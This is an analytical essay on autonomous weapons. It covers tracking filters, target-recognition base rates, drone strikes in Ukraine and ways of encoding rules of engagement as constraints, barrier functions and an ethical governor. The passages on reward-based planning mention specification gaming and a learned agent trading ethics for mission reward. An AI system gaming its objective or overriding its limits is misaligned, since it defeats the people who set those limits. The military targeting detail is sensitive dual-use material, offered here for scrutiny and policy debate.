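Here $K$ is the fraction of the gap between prediction and measurement that the filter adds to the prediction. The measurement was more certain than the prediction, so the new estimate $\hat{x}$ moves almost three quarters of the way towards it. The new variance $P$ corresponds to a typical error of about 2.6 m, smaller than the prediction's 5 m or the camera's 3 m. A full tracker does the same with position and speed in two or three dimensions, using matrices instead of single numbers.

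The formula for the new variance does not include the measured position, so the filter would still have reported a variance of 6.6 if the camera had measured 112 m instead of 106 m. The variance measures how precisely the filter has located an object, assuming the measurement came from the same object as before, and it can't be used to check that assumption.

### Matching detections to tracks

A single picture of the road may contain a truck, a tractor and a sun-warmed rock, and the software must work out which detection belongs to which track. Engineers call this *data association*. The software usually starts by ignoring detections outside a *gate*, a zone around the predicted position. In the example, the gap between prediction and measurement has a variance of 25 + 9 = 34, or a typical size of 5.8 m. A gate that extends three times that distance accepts any detection within about 17.5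 m of the prediction.

If several detections fall inside the gate, the simplest rule takes the nearest, which works on an empty road but fails in traffic. Suppose the software predicts one truck at 100 m and another at 110 m, but both have sped up a little and the camera detects vehicles at 106 m and 120 m. A program that pairs the closest match first will assign the 106 m detection to the second truck, whose predicted position is only 4 m away. This leaves the first truck with a detection 20 m from its predicted position, outside its gate. Better programs compare complete sets of pairings and choose the correct set here because its squared gaps add up to 136, compared with 416 for the wrong one. Some trackers also keep several possible pairings for a few seconds until later images rule some out, and many compare the objects' appearance. Appearance helps less when two trucks are the same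 model and the camera detects only heat.

When the truck goes behind trees, the tracker receives no detections. It then *coasts*, meaning it keeps predicting the truck's position without correcting the prediction, and its uncertainty grows. If the truck's speed is uncertain by 3 m/s, the gate extends about 15 m either way after one second and about 91 m after ten. On a road with a vehicle every 50 m, the larger gate contains three or four vehicles.

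Designers therefore limit how long a track may coast before the software drops it. The drone loses the truck at every clump of trees if the limit is too short, but the track can jump to another object if it is too long. Suppose the truck stops behind a barn just as a milk lorry comes out at 112 m. The lorry is the only detection in the gate, so the filter accepts it, moves the estimate to 108.8 m and outputs the usual variance of 6.6. The track then follows the lorry but keeps the truck's history and label.

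### How often a label is right

Recognition software attaches that label, and its accuracy in tests can mislead people badly. Imagine a recogniser that finds 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags only 2% of all others. Send it over a district where 1 vehicle in 200 is military. Among 10,000 vehicles there are 50 military ones, and it flags 47.5 of them on average. It also flags 2% of the other 9,950, which is 199. The share of alarms that are right is

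$$\frac{47.5}{47.5 + 199} \approx 19\%$$

Four out of five alarms are therefore false, even though the software is rarely wrong about any one vehicle. This happens because the *base rate*, the share of military vehicles among everything in the camera's view, is low.

| Military share of the traffic | Alarms that are right, with 2% of others wrongly flagged | Alarms that are right, with 0.1% wrongly flagged |
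|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 19% | 83% |
| 1 in 20 | 71% | 98% |
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 99.9% |

When the program labels a vehicle as military, it is nearly always right on a road at the front, where half the traffic is military, but usually wrong on a country road behind the front, where little of the traffic is. A good result in a trial full of enemy vehicles is therefore weak evidence that the labels will be reliable at the patrol's junction, which civilians also use. By choosing where to send the drone, the commander changes how reliable its labels are, even though the software stays the same.

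Tracking can help here because it gives the recogniser more than one look at a vehicle. If two looks were independent, a vehicle flagged twice in the 1-in-200 district would be military about 92% of the time. Successive pictures of one vehicle are far from independent, though, because a tarpaulin-covered farm trailer that resembles a rocket launcher will probably still resemble one a second later. A view from another angle, or from a different kind of sensor, helps much more than another hundred frames from the same camera.

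### The argument for delegating tracking

The argument that tracking is only a low-level function has three premises:

1. A tracker estimates where an object is and how it is moving, and nothing else.
2. A person chooses which object to attack.
3. The object that the weapon hits is the one that the person chose.

If all of them hold, an army can let a machine track targets without letting it make any decision to use force. There are good reasons to accept this argument. Nothing in the Kalman filter represents hostility or military value, and air traffic controllers use much the same mathematics to follow airliners. A machine also tracks better than a tired soldier because it can compare dozens of pictures a second without interruption. The human skill it replaces is mostly hand-eye coordination, so using software to keep a camera centred on a truck doesn't remove any human moral judgment.

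The premise about what a tracker estimates holds for a simple filter. Whether the other two premises hold depends on the system around the tracker, which armies have built in very different ways.

### A person confirms each target

The US Army tested software called Firestorm at Project Convergence, an experiment at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona from 11 August to 18 September 2020. Firestorm gathered data from satellites, drones and ground sensors, ranked possible targets and worked out which weapon was best placed to hit each one. Breaking Defense's *A Slew To A Kill* (2020) reports that it could also turn a vehicle's roof-mounted gun towards a target. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the exercise, said that a person still had to confirm that a detected force was hostile, and that "the human has to pull the trigger."

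In one scenario, a ground robot moved into a town and fired on "enemy" forces after a person approved. Its recognition software then identified a T-72 tank that was out of range of its weapons. According to Breaking Defense (2020), the robot sent the tank's details over the network and called for artillery, again with human approval. A person therefore chose each object before anyone fired at it, as the argument requires.

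Army officials claimed that the time from collecting sensor data to ordering a weapon to fire fell from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. According to C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020), they also said the figure depended on the quality of the network and the number of links in it. The speed makes the system attractive, but if the whole chain takes 20 seconds, the person has only part of that time to look at a picture and decide whether the label is a true or false alarm.

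Coffman called the recognition software "brittle" in Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield*, and said that it needed more training data and more work on moving vehicles over rough ground. His criticism carries weight because he was running the exercise and had reason to praise it. Five years later, Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, described Army researchers as still aiming to bring such recognition to small drones.

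Firestorm's ranking of targets weakens the premise about human choice more than Coffman's account suggests. If forty vehicles are in view and the software puts three at the top of a list, the officer picks from three, so the program has done most of the narrowing before he makes the final choice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Project Convergence* lists "conditional autonomy in target detection, recognition, and prioritization" among the draft aims for the next year's exercise, which groups ranking with functions that sound purely technical. The Army's own language was also loose. A U.S. Army article about the 2020 exercise referred to artificial intelligence "that can autonomously engage a target", which Coffman had said was "nowhere on the scope". His account is more specific about who did what, and the reports of the scenarios agree with it.

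One attack at Yuma failed simply because a communication link dropped out. A drone had passed target data to a second drone, which was to drop a guided munition, and the munition missed the target. Losing the link was a minor problem in a desert exercise, but it happens constantly in Ukraine, where both armies jam radio signals. Drone makers have responded by having the drone's onboard computer control the last part of the attack.

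### The link fails after a person has chosen

In November 2025, a Ukrainian drone lost contact with its operator and then struck what was probably a Russian tank. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, describes the strike in Salon. The operator had selected the target, and the guidance system steered the drone through the final stage of the attack. Engineers call this *terminal guidance*. One Ukrainian module that McAuliffe describes can track a target and guide a drone over the last 500 m.

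Terminal guidance is well documented because the people who use it describe it openly. In 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, Major Danylo Polozhukhno of a Ukrainian unmanned systems regiment says that his unit's drones can lock on to targets, follow them and steer themselves over the last few metres, but that an operator always takes part. Russia uses similar guidance on some of its Geran long-range drones, according to McAuliffe. She knows of no reliable count of drones with this guidance, but thinks they are a small percentage of the millions that both sides have used.

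An attack drone flying at 25 m/s, a modest speed, covers the last 500 m in 20 seconds. If a jammer has cut the link, the operator can't call off the attack during that time, even if the target's crew climbs out with their hands up or an ambulance stops alongside. This is a loss of control, but older weapons involve it too. A mortar bomb may take as long to come down, and nobody can recall it. The American Javelin, an anti-tank missile in service since the 1990s, follows its target by itself once the gunner has locked on and fired. If firing a Javelin at a tank is acceptable, it is hard to see why letting a drone finish the same attack would be wrong merely because its link was jammed.

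There is also a humane argument for the drone's terminal guidance. Without it, a jammed drone with a live warhead comes down wherever it is heading. A good tracker makes the warhead more likely to explode at the place a person picked.

Ukraine's interceptor drones are an even stronger case. According to Outlook India, the defence ministry describes a new generation in which an operator selects an incoming Shahed-type attack drone and orders the attack, and the interceptor can then guide itself and engage. The target has no crew, and there are few objects in the sky around it that the tracker could confuse with it.

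Losing the link doesn't by itself turn tracking into selection, because a person has already chosen the tank and the machine's task is to reach it. But unlike a mortar bomb, which falls where the crew aimed it, a drone with a tracker can change its point of impact in flight. The whole case for terminal guidance therefore depends on the drone hitting the object the person chose.

### The tracker picks up the wrong vehicle

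Suppose an operator locks on to a tank 500 m away, a jammer cuts the link, and smoke hides the tank for several seconds. When the smoke clears, the tank has turned behind a house and a tractor is crossing the road. The tractor is inside the tracking gate. If the program attaches the track to the tractor, the drone hits it.

No person selected the tractor. An engineer would reasonably record a tracking error, but the software still determined what the drone attacked. It compared the objects in view and picked the one that best matched a stored description. This is target selection, even though the program was only supposed to keep following a target already chosen.

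A brief gap causes little difficulty when there is only one candidate. If the tank passes behind a telegraph pole for a tenth of a second, the object that emerges is almost certainly the tank. The difficulty grows with the length of the gap and the number of similar objects nearby. There is no exact moment at which following becomes choosing, but a usable sign is that the gate contains more than one plausible object, because the software is then choosing between them.

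This makes it possible to write a rule that keeps tracking within its intended role. If the tracker loses the object that a person chose, it may search for that object for a fixed time. If it finds two candidates, or none, it must refer the decision to the operator. If it has no link to the operator, the drone must break off the attack and come down somewhere harmless. Software that follows this rule can still fail to hit the target, but it has much less scope to substitute another. A program that keeps searching for anything that looks like a tank is selecting targets, even if its maker calls it tracking.

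Under this rule, smoke would defeat many attacks, and an enemy would soon learn to use it. An army defending a village against a column of tanks, with no civilians in sight, might reasonably accept a longer search than one attacking a single vehicle in a town. A longer search could mean fewer missed targets but more risk to bystanders, so the commander should be able to see and change the setting for search length, like the penalty for losing the ground robot in the flood. McAuliffe's point about the missing counts also applies here, because outsiders can't work out how often a drone attacks the wrong object without knowing how many terminal-guidance attacks take place.

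### A person chooses the area, and software chooses the object

The premise about human choice fails completely when people send a weapon to an area and leave it to find a target there, because they have chosen the area, and usually a class of object, but not the particular object. The International Committee of the Red Cross likewise defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and apply force to targets without further human intervention. The ships' guns Phalanx and Goalkeeper also meet this definition, but very little other than a missile flies fast and straight at a warship, so an object that fits their criteria is unusually likely to be a missile.

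The best-known claim of such an attack on people comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. He told *New Scientist* that Ukrainian forces tested ten quadcopters with a "Terminator mode" around Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about 2024. According to 24 Kanal's account of the interview, the drones flew to a set area and searched it using AI, and nobody could see their video or call them back. Piloted drones then inspected the area and found dead Russian soldiers and destroyed equipment, which Kokhanovskyy summed up as a couple of soldiers and one truck.

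This is thin evidence for such a large claim. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. 24 Kanal points out that nobody has published video or other direct proof, and that the conclusion rests on the inspection afterwards. On an active front, other weapons could have caused the deaths and burnt the truck. The reported losses also don't account for most of the ten drones, since several may have hit one target or none. McAuliffe adds that some reports call the drones preprogrammed, so it is unclear whether they selected targets independently. Kokhanovskyy may well be telling the truth, but he has an interest in the story because he develops drones and would like Ukraine's rules to allow more autonomy.

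If his account is right, the software may not have needed to recognise much. He said that the drones would kill everything they found in the zone. If every person and vehicle there is an enemy, almost any detection is correct, and a crude recogniser is enough. Civilians are then protected only if people have correctly judged that the zone contains none, and if that is still true when the drones arrive. Such software could easily mistake a family returning for its belongings for a squad of soldiers.

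Most of the evidence about Russia's V2U attack drone comes from its hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency took one apart and found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer made for robots. The V2U had been in combat since February 2025. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* adds that the agency assesses that the drone navigates by comparing live camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, so it relies less on satellite navigation.

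A powerful computer proves only that the drone could run recognition software, since the same chip could be used just for navigation. McAuliffe offers better evidence: variants recovered in late 2025 no longer carried the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator's control. Without a link, no person could have picked the object during the last part of the flight. But a person could still have programmed a building's coordinates before launch, which would make the drone more like an old cruise missile than a weapon that selects its own targets. The V2U is therefore good evidence that Russia has built a drone able to choose its own targets, but weaker evidence that it did so in any particular attack.

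Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukraine had also tested a drone that selects targets without a radio link, using it in attacks in occupied Crimea. The reported targets were fuel stores and military equipment. McAuliffe notes that Ukraine has not mass-produced the drone, and no one has reported deaths from those attacks. An official's admission about his own side is stronger evidence than a claim about the enemy, but Fedorov gave few details that others could check.

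### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. A *New York Times* investigation published on 24 August concluded that people had directed the drone to the gas station and that its software had then picked the final aim point, probably propane tanks.

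The conclusion comes from Ukrainian air defence commanders, drone specialists and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives their reasons. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones that investigators examined had cameras and Jetson Orin computer modules, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The data on the module were unencrypted, so the specialists could view its terrain images and read its code. They said the code showed what kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack.

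The code is the strongest of this evidence, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates has no use for a list of object classes to attack. But the public has only the Ukrainian specialists' description of the code. The missing antennas are weaker evidence. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that they alone would not prove that a drone chose its own target, because it could have flown a programmed route. The radio silence has the same weakness.

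The journalists saw and photographed two other drones that had not exploded. Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the photographs were its own, but this does not show what the modules were doing. Meduza points out that the article does not show wreckage from the drone that killed the three people. Rzeczpospolita says the two drones the journalists saw came from earlier attacks, while Meduza's wording suggests that they came from the same attack. Outlook India says Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in how the world sees its weapons. Still, the different kinds of evidence fit together, and it seems more likely than not that software picked the aim point.

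Rzeczpospolita reports that, according to Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the strike is the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, if the findings about it hold up.

Whether the drone was "fully autonomous" depends on which decision the words describe. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) uses the phrase, as do many headlines. McAuliffe calls the strike a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting than the V2U's, because people chose the gas station. Her description is more exact, since the operators selected the place and, in effect, the class of object, and the software selected the object. The legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that the operators "selected a target category,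 not a victim". He is right about the tanks, but he understates the operators' responsibility. They sent an explosive drone to a gas station in a city, where anyone would expect civilians. A pilot steering it by hand into a propane tank could have killed as many people.

The software did not select the victims either. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone never reached its target. It failed to get round a building near the gas station, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. On this account, the recogniser may have identified the tanks correctly. The immediate failure was in movement, the function that looks safest to delegate, and it killed three people because the drone was carrying a warhead through a city.

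## Turning human rules into limits a machine can follow

A company commander can write "keep at least 200 m from the village," and a lieutenant will know what she means. The robot's planner needs the village's outline in map coordinates, a way to measure the robot's distance from it, and an instruction for what to do if the only bridge is 150 m from the nearest house. People have to settle all this before the robot leaves, and their choices determine whether it follows the rule when the rule conflicts with the mission.

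### Six kinds of rule

Armies already set such limits for people through *rules of engagement*, a military authority's orders on when, where and against whom its forces may use force. Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy argues in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that such rules suit military AI because staffs can write them for one mission and change them as events develop. The rules can confine a system to a zone or a list of tasks, set time checks, name targets it may not engage, and specify when an operator must inform a superior.

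Most soldiers never read the full rules. They often carry a card with a simplified version and fill the gaps with training and common sense. A software planner has no way to fill those gaps, so the kind of rule it is given matters a good deal.

| Kind of rule | Example from the patrol | What the software has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Stay inside the drawn area and 200 m from the village | The robot's position and the outlines on the map |
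| Time | Reach the junction by 05:00 | The time and the remaining travel time |
| Target class | If the mortar section fires, it may not fire at an ambulance | What the detected object is |
| Permission | Pass any request for force to a person | Whether an authorised person has said yes |
| Report | Report every vehicle | Whether a vehicle is there and whether the message arrived |
| Judgement | A strike on the truck must be proportionate | Nothing that a sensor can measure |

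Permission rules are the easiest to encode, as long as the software treats no answer as a refusal. Area and time rules need only a position, a map and a clock. A rule about target classes is only as reliable as the recognition software, and on a quiet country road most of that software's alarms are false. The judgement in the last row is *proportionality*. The law prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, but the two have no common unit.

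### Constraint, cost or reward

Engineers can put a rule into a planner in three ways, which differ most when obeying the rule would hurt the mission. Suppose the near bridge is 150 m from the village, and going to the next one would add 40 minutes and make the robot late.

If the village limit is a *hard constraint*, the planner discards every route that crosses the line, regardless of the route's advantages. The robot takes the far bridge and arrives late. If there is no far bridge, it reports that it cannot reach the junction.

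If the limit is a *cost*, the planner adds a penalty to any route that crosses the line, then picks the route with the lowest total. With a penalty worth 30 minutes, the robot uses the near bridge. With a penalty worth 60 minutes, it takes the detour, but if a fallen tree lengthens the detour to 70 minutes, the robot uses the near bridge again. A commander who wants a penalty to work as a ban has to guess the worst delay the robot will ever meet. Penalties are better for preferences, such as staying off the skyline where possible.

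Engineers can also build the rule into the *reward*, the score that a system learns to maximise by trial and error. Suppose that in training, arriving on time earns 100 points and entering the zone loses 50. A system that has learned this perfectly will enter the zone whenever that raises its chance of arriving on time by more than 50 percentage points. Raising the penalty to 200 removes the incentive, but the robot's behaviour still depends on how well it learned and how closely the real village resembles the ones in training. An officer also cannot read the rule in the finished network. If she wants to change the distance to 300 m, engineers may have to retrain the system, unless they made the distance one of its inputs.

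In 2022 Brutzman and colleagues objected that reward-driven systems may put the reward for a mission goal above ethical behaviour, especially when the system has learned its rewards or its policy. The arithmetic above supports their objection. But it concerns rules that must never be broken, and rewards can be used to train a system in things that nobody knows how to write as a constraint, such as how to move a company under cover.

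### Doctrine as a reward

The German army and Airbus have tried the reward method on a simulated battalion. In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to command up to ten companies in a turn-based battle, in which one side attacks an area and the other holds it. The agent writes its orders using 22 words and symbols, including "attack", "move", "observe" and the ten digits, and hand-written scripts carry out the orders.

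The human operator also states a priority, such as attacking as quickly as possible or losing as few troops as possible, in a sentence that becomes part of the agent's input. During training, each priority had its own reward. Training took seven days on one server and a billion simulated steps.

The same trained agent moved its companies differently under the two priorities, so an operator can change the priority in mid-battle without retraining it. An agent trained on three priorities learned more slowly at first than one trained on a single priority, but later did better. Möbius and colleagues attribute its later advantage to having explored more.

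This is good evidence that software can learn to follow a commander's priorities, but weak evidence that it can learn to obey rules, because "as few losses as possible" sets no fixed limit that the agent could break. Möbius and colleagues report movements and win rates, but not how often the agent broke a limit. They also warn that an agent rewarded for destroying enemies but not for avoiding casualties may neglect everything except destroying enemies. This is an example of *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on the objective as written while defeating its purpose.

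Möbius and colleagues use hard constraints in their own design for rules that must not be broken. For example, the software stops the agent from issuing orders to companies that no longer exist. They think intervening in the simulation itself is especially necessary for fixed boundaries such as no-go areas. A programmer can make a simulated field impassable by changing a number, but that doesn't block the real field, so a real robot needs a separate program to enforce the boundary.

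### A safety filter at the village boundary

The safety filter is a program that blocks or alters any command that would break a hard constraint. A *control barrier function* makes the robot slow down as it approaches a line it must not cross. The simplest filter would order the robot to stop only when it reached the line, which is too late at 40 km/h.

Let $h$ be the robot's distance beyond the 200 m limit, so that $h = 50$ m when it is 250 m from the village. The filter requires

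$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where $dh/dt$ is the rate at which the distance changes (negative when the robot is approaching) and $\alpha$ is a number that an engineer chooses. With $\alpha = 0.1$ per second and $h = 50$ m, the right-hand side is −5, so the robot may close at no more than 5 m/s.

| Distance from the village | $h$ | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 310 m | 110 m | Approach at up to 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) |
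| 250 m | 50 m | Approach at up to 5 m/s |
| 210 m | 10 m | Approach at up to 1 m/s |
| 200 m | 0 | No approach |
| 190 m | −10 m | Withdraw at 1 m/s or faster |

If the robot satisfies the condition at every moment, then $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$. Starting from 50 m and approaching as fast as the filter allows, the robot has 18 m left after 10 seconds and 2.5 m after 30. The distance never reaches zero.

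When a command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the condition. If the robot is 250 m from the village and the planner commands 8 m/s straight towards it, the filter cuts the speed to 5 m/s. If the planner commands 8 m/s at 60° to that line, the robot approaches the village at only 4 m/s, so the filter changes nothing.

The proof doesn't depend on the planner, so the limit would hold even if the planner were a neural network that nobody understands or a language model that misplaces vehicles. This is a strong argument for delegating movement, because engineers can examine one short program instead of a large one. But the proof is only valid under several assumptions about the robot and its surroundings.

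The filter works only if the robot's estimated position and its map are both right. If a jammer shifts the estimated position 30 m away from the village, the filter will stop the robot at a computed distance of 200 m when the true distance is 170 m. Engineers can cover an ordinary error of 15 m by moving the line out to 215 m, but no fixed margin is enough against an enemy who feeds the receiver false signals. The filter also cannot protect a house built after the survey for the map.

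The limit only works if the vehicle responds as its model predicts. A robot that follows the limit exactly must brake at $\alpha$ times its speed, which at 11 m/s with $\alpha = 0.1$ is a gentle 1.1 m/s². With $\alpha = 1$, the robot could keep its full speed until it was 11 m from the line, but would then have to brake at 11 m/s², which is more than its tyres can deliver. A vehicle that needs 20 m to stop from 40 km/h brakes at about 3 m/s², so $\alpha$ should stay below about 0.28, and lower still to allow for delays and mud. If the robot slides down a wet bank towards the village, its wheel commands no longer control $dh/dt$.

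Finally, the limits have to leave the robot at least one permitted command. A ground robot outside the limit can always stop, but a fixed-wing drone can't, so its filter has to keep enough room for a turn.

### Orders that a person and a robot can both read

A barrier function limits a quantity that changes smoothly, such as a distance, but it can't express rules like "ask before you do that" or "if the search fails, go home". The Naval Postgraduate School, whose three-level scheme puts the mission rules at the top, has a method for expressing such rules.

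Its researchers write a mission as a flow chart of goals. Each goal ends in success, in failure, or in a third result, "constraint", when the robot recognises that carrying on would break a rule. The orders specify what follows each result. Applied to the patrol's ground robot, a simple version might be:

| Goal | Success | Failure | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive to the junction | Go to 2 | Go to 4 | Go to 3 |
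| 2. Watch the road until 06:00 | Go to 4 | Go to 4 | Go to 3 |
| 3. Halt and ask the commander | End, await new orders | Go to 4 | Go to 4 |
| 4. Return to the start | End | Stop and wait for recovery | Stop and wait for recovery |

The chart has no loops, so the mission can unfold in only a finite number of ways, in this case 23. The company commander can rehearse all of them by playing the robot herself, typing one of the three results each time the program announces a goal. She might notice that the robot turns back when it gets no answer to its question, and decide that she would rather it waited. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) proposes that a senior mission specialist approve orders after such a rehearsal and accept legal responsibility for errors in them. The specialist doesn't have to be a programmer. The researchers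 wrote the program that runs the orders in 14 lines of Prolog, a logic programming language, and an example mission in 28.

The method replaced the Phoenix submarine's written rules. The researchers came to see those rules as seriously flawed because nobody could test all their consequences. A hidden contradiction could make the submarine unpredictable, and an officer can hardly take responsibility for a mission whose course she couldn't have foreseen.

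Rehearsal covers only the chart. "Drive to the junction" is one box on it, but the software that carries out that step uses the terrain map and thousands of rollouts, and no one can try every case. The researchers therefore set a time limit. If the software takes too long, the goal counts as a failure, and the robot follows the orders already written for that failure. This works well when a robot gets lost in a wood, but it doesn't help when the robot drives through a garden and the software reports success.

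Brutzman and colleagues explained in 2022 that the software can also check before launch whether the chosen vehicle has the means to recognise an imminent breach of each constraint, and reject the mission if it does not. This would catch an order to avoid ships given to a vehicle without sonar. But the check relies on a database of the vehicle's abilities filled in by a person, and an entry listing a camera as able to identify ambulances does not show how often it identifies them correctly.

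The "constraint" result is also rather vague. In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017), it can mean that finishing the phase would be unethical, that time has run out, or that the robot cannot tell whether it has succeeded. A commander would respond differently to each, so the message she receives should include the reason.

The sea trials support only part of this. The Phoenix completed its missions in the water but could not branch when a phase failed. A larger successor, the Aries, did branch on success and failure in Monterey Bay. Neither robot tested the ethical "constraint" result, which the researchers thought of later and ran in simulations, including a combat model that the US Army and Marine Corps use for analysis. The school's robots also work underwater, where, as Brutzman and colleagues point out, there are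 few civilians. A robot outside a village will more often face harder cases than the one in their example, in which an enemy submarine escapes into a marine preserve that the robot may not enter, and the robot either goes home or refers the decision to its commanders.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, applied the idea of a filter to force itself. With money from the US Army Research Office, he and two colleagues built a prototype *ethical governor*, which they named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and works in four steps:

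1. It turns sensor data and mission information into statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
2. It checks the prohibitions. If any applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an obligation, meaning an order that requires an attack in this situation. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
4. It compares weapons and release points, and looks for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to others. If even the best option would do more harm than the target's importance allows, it blocks the attack.

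The laws of war are kept in a permanent store, which nobody can change without two-key permission, and the rules of engagement for the mission are kept in a temporary one.

The team tested the governor on a simulated armed drone whose other software tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery counted as a cultural site, so the governor blocked the attack. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a weapon release point that spared both buildings and allowed the attack, although it might kill the people in the taxi.

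Arkin's case for such a system is that soldiers regularly break the laws of war, and a machine that followed them more reliably would kill fewer civilians. Another advantage is that the governor acts only on attacks that other software has already proposed, so adding it to an armed robot can stop or soften an attack but can't start one. If armies are going to field such robots anyway, it is hard to object to adding this check.

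The main objection is that the hard part, identifying objects correctly, happens before the governor starts. The governor receives each object with a label and a certainty, and compares the certainty with a threshold that someone set before the mission. Arkin's team openly assumed that accurate labelling would become possible. If the recogniser labels a farm trailer as a military target with 95% certainty, the governor can approve an attack on it even if its own logic is flawless.

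The calculations in the fourth step are also less objective than they look. The team invented the blast radius figures and the table of acceptable harm, which allows "low" collateral damage for a target of importance 2 and "high" for one of importance 5. The program can find the least harmful release point much faster than a person can, but it can't judge whether attacking a convoy is worth a taxi driver's life. Whoever filled in the table already made that judgement, without seeing the taxi.

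Brutzman and colleagues criticise the wider ambition of building a machine that is itself morally responsible, with a robotic version of guilt, because it needs artificial intelligence that didn't exist when they wrote in 2013. That criticism is fair for the guilt but less so for the governor, which uses ordinary logic and did run. They also report an argument from critics of armed drones that this kind of technology makes new missions feasible, and that those missions kill civilians whom no one would otherwise have put at risk. The argument applies to the governor too, because an army that trusts it may send armed robots into towns that it would previously have left alone.

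It is also unclear whether any army wanted one. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Defense Department meant to use the design, and that researchers who hand in such projects "get little or no feedback".

### Rules that resist encoding

If a target has surrendered or is wounded, one branch of the governor's program reclassifies the target as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. The logic is correct, but it's useless until other software establishes that the person has surrendered.

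A drone may have only a dozen pixels in a thermal image from which to tell whether a person is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A man with his arms up may be surrendering, waving to a friend or about to throw a grenade. A crew climbing out of a burning tank may be giving up or running for cover. A badly wounded soldier may make no sign at all. People judge such scenes from what happened a minute earlier and what they would do themselves, and they still make mistakes.

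Kevin Schieman of West Point argues in *LAWS and the Law* that following laws demands far more than it seems to. He names three difficulties: the rules are of very different kinds, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them calls for reasoning with no fixed boundary on what is relevant. The patrol runs into at least the last two. "Report every vehicle" seems simple, but it is unclear whether a horse and cart counts as a vehicle. A ceasefire announced on the radio at 04:45 would also change the significance of the truck without any change in the truck itself.

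A measurable limit, such as "never attack anyone whose hands are above his shoulders", is worth adding as an extra prohibition, but it can't replace the rule against attacking people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Although it would save some lives with little drawback, it wouldn't protect a wounded man whose hands are down, and enemy soldiers would soon advance with their hands up to avoid being attacked.

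Defenders of autonomous weapons have proposed similar substitutes for proportionality: keeping the weapons to places without civilians, having commanders judge each planned strike in advance, or giving every type of military equipment a "price tag" of acceptable civilian harm. The first two leave the judgement to a person and give the machine an area rule or a permission rule, which machines handle well. The price tag is weaker because it would set the same limit on civilian harm for a tank about to fire on a field hospital and the same tank in a repair yard, although the military advantage of destroying them is very different.

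For most rules that are hard to encode, the practical course is to write a different rule that sends the question to a person. The patrol order does this with the rule "pass any request for force to a person."

### When no action satisfies every rule

Even perfectly encoded rules can conflict. Suppose the flood spreads until the only dry ground inside the commander's area is within 200 m of the village. The ground robot can leave the area, approach the village, or stay where it is and be flooded.

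*Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026) separates conflicts in the rules themselves from conflicts that arise in a situation. If one order is to "radio every hour" and another is to "keep radio silence", a careful reader can find the contradiction before launch. The flood is a situational conflict, in which the rules are consistent but time, space or missing information prevents the machine from obeying them all. Jones and colleagues think no one can foresee all of these conflicts, and they tested several in simulations of an uncrewed ship.

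In one scenario, the ship has urgent orders to return to port. When it is 20 nautical miles out, it discovers that a sailor has gone overboard, somewhere between 25 and 35 miles from port. It has enough fuel to go back about 10 miles, minus whatever the search uses. Over 1,000 simulated runs, a policy that weighed the value of a rescue against the value of getting home seemed to balance the two sensibly, but in some runs the ship found the sailor, recalculated and left him in the water.

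Few people would accept abandoning a sailor in sight, even if they accepted the calculation behind it. A ship may have to give up a search, but once the sailor is in sight, rescuing him is a duty. Jones and colleagues wrote a policy that let the ship abandon a search but not a sailor it had spotted. This policy did almost as well on the original measures. The mistake was therefore to treat "rescue" as one rule with a single weight.

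In another case, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the uncrewed ship can reach only one in time. Ranking the rules doesn't help it choose, because the same duty applies to all four attacks. Jones and colleagues compared going to the nearest ship, the ship with the highest ransom, and the ship with the highest ransom multiplied by the chance of arriving in time. The third method avoided the most ransom on average.

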